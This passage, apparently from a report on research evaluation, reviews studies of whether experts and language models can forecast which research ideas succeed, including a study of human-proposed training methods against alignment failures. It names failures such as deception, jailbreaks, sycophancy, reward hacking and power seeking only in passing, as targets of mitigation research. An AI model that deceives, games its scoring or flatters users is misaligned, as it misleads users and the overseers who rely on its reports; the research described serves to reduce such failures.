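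The results were partly predictable, though. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 test pairs and on 64.4 per cent of the 45 that the experts judged. It beat the experts by only seven pairs on those 45, which could be chance, but 77 per cent on the full set could not be. It was also right on 63.6 per cent of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, with an interval from about 47 to 78 per cent.

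Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained similar figures with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained the model to predict which idea in a pair scored higher on a particular benchmark. It was right 77.1 per cent of the time, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, which is far larger but had no special training. Their main test set covers the same years as the training data, so the model may have learned which kinds of method did well in that period, which a forecaster can't know in advance. The test set also compares results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues avoided because differences in experimental settings can decide the outcome. Mule and colleagues do report that the skill carried over to newer results in other fields.

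#### Scores before and after the work

A second way to test expert judgement is to carry out the proposals. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used 43 ideas for research on language models, six of them about safety. People proposed 19 of the ideas and an AI system proposed 24, and experts had already scored the written versions. A different researcher then carried out each idea, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Other experts scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed them.

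| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A funder relying on the scores given before the experiments would have preferred the AI system's ideas. After the experiments, the human ideas scored slightly higher, though with 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. Individual ideas' scores before and after the experiments were mostly weakly correlated, and the excitement scores for the AI system's ideas were negatively correlated.

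Si and colleagues had a handful of reviewers per idea for both sets of scores, and the resulting noise weakens any correlation. The later scores are also opinions, although the reviewers had seen the results. Even so, scores fell much more for the AI system's ideas than for the human ones, so the first reviewers had systematically overrated the AI ideas. This is a reason for caution about TASTE, where every proposal came from a model, although a newer one. The preferences its researchers agreed on might also change after someone had done the work.

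### Thirty ideas for fixing alignment failures

The closest evidence on safety methods themselves comes from the human baseline in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of AI systems that do alignment research. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had all written a paper on at least one of the alignment failures in the study. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a training method that would reduce a particular failure, such as deception or compliance with harmful requests.

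The team implemented each idea faithfully on a small language model and tested it on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. This scoring is harsh because a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, however much it helps on the rest. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

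The ideas covered seven failures. On four of them (deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy and prompt injection), at least one idea scored above zero while preserving capability. The best of seven ideas for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, closed 10 per cent of the gap. The best of four ideas for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence, closed 12 per cent.

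On the other three failures, no idea passed both tests. Five researchers' ideas on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, all got zero. So did four ideas on social bias. The only idea on power seeking closed 23 per cent of the safety gap but failed the capability check.

These results show how often a researcher's first proposal works. They don't show whether experts can rank proposals, because nobody asked the 28 researchers to compare the ideas. A panel might have been able to pick out the best of the six ideas on deception in advance. On reward hacking, whichever of the five ideas the panel ranked first would have scored zero, so a top ranking doesn't show that a method works.

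Before running the experiments, the team could, with little effort, have asked each researcher to rank the ideas for each failure. But the 30 ideas form only 61 pairs that address the same failure, and 16 of those would be ties because all the ideas on reward hacking and social bias scored zero. That leaves at most 45 pairs, as few as in the test by Wen and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the researchers and the AI systems as directly comparable, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI systems could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best. They also caution that the 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in alignment, since people at leading laboratories could have more time, resources and incentive to develop an idea, and that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a deployed model behaves. For these reasons,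 the human ideas might have done better in normal working conditions, though it is unclear by how much.

### What combining forecasts achieves in other fields

Social scientists have much more evidence on whether a group of experts can pick the better of two options, because they often collect forecasts before running a large experiment. Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* used seven randomised experiments on subjects such as vaccination in Sweden, cash transfers and psychotherapy in Kenya, and women's employment in Jordan. Across the seven, 863 academics, mostly economists, predicted the size of the policies' effects.

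Otis then compared the policies in 161 pairs. Individual experts ranked the better policy higher 65 per cent of the time. To simulate panels, he drew groups of experts at random, averaged their forecasts and checked which policy had the higher average. Groups of ten were right about 82 per cent of the time, and groups of 30 were right 86 per cent. For pairs whose measured effects differed more clearly, groups of 30 were right 92 per cent of the time.

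Otis explained that as a group grows, its average approaches the average of the whole pool of experts, whether that average is right or wrong. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of 31 experts who were each right 65 per cent of the time would be right about 96 per cent of the time. Otis's groups of 30 were right only 86 per cent of the time, probably because the experts shared some mistakes and found some comparisons much harder than others. Individual experts were close to chance when comparing ways to encourage mask wearing in the United States, but did well when comparing psychotherapy with cash in Kenya.

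#### Forecasts carry more information than ballots

The gain from combining experts' judgments came from averaging their numerical forecasts. In the Swedish experiment, a payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points. Only 55 per cent of individual experts expected the payment to do better, but the average forecast of a group of 30 favored it nearly every time.

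If those experts had voted for one policy or the other, a majority of 31 would have chosen the payment only about 71 per cent of the time, assuming that none had predicted equal effects. The averages did better because the experts who favoured the payment must have expected a larger gap than those who favoured information. Votes and ranked ballots give each expert equal weight, whatever gap they expected. A statistical model fitted to ballots can estimate how strongly the panel as a whole leans towards a method, but not how large a difference each expert expected.

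The success of Otis's panels is therefore not evidence that a short ballot would work as well, especially since his experts forecast every policy in their experiment.

#### Which experts to ask

The kind of expert matters too. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people with the results of an experiment on 32,059 people that tested 75 hypothesised effects. The forecasts were about ways to reduce hostility between supporters of rival American parties, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence.

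Academics and practitioners, meaning people who work on the problem directly, were both better than members of the public at judging which interventions would work. Practitioners were better than academics at identifying interventions that would work and the best performers, while academics were better at identifying those that wouldn't work and the worst performers.

These were forecasts of how effective each intervention would be, as in Otis's study, not short ballots. But they suggest that a ballot's format and its panel should suit each other. A top-3 ballot covers only the best methods, which the practitioners in this study judged well. The academics were good at spotting failures, and a ballot would use that skill if it also covered the three worst methods. It is unclear who in AI safety corresponds to the practitioners, though engineers who train and test deployed models are one candidate.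 Chu and colleagues note that the better choice of forecaster depends on how bad each type of error is. If missing a method that works is worse than funding one that fails, a panel should probably lean towards people who are good at recognising successes.

Choosing the most specialised or most confident experts may not help. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was a good guide to the actual effects, although forecasters tended to overestimate them. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference, which counts against asking experts only about their own categories, as IAPS's survey does. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

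That last finding matters for TASTE because Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements of strongly confident researchers. This filter raised agreement, but if confidence works among safety researchers as it does among social science forecasters, it could also have lowered accuracy. But the two groups do different tasks, and the TASTE researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final confidence ratings, which may make those ratings more meaningful. The TASTE data can't show whether the filter lowered accuracy, because nobody has carried out the proposals.

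Expert forecasts should also be tested against a simple rule, not just against the public's forecasts. *When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public* reports that 242 academics predicted the effects of 11 climate interventions better than 574 members of the public, but no better than a simple heuristic. A safety panel could be compared with, for instance, a rule that ranks methods by how well they did on last year's benchmarks.

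Organisers could test their own panel by adding a few forecasting questions to the ballot. For example, they could ask each expert to predict the effect sizes in ten safety experiments whose results are due within months. Comparing the predictions with the results would show whether the panel does better than guessing and whether a few members do much better than the rest. The organisers could then give those members more weight, provided they checked the weights on a second set of experiments, since the best of thirty guessers on ten questions will look impressive by luck. This record would be most relevant to methods with measurable results, such as adversarial training, and much less relevant to interpretability.
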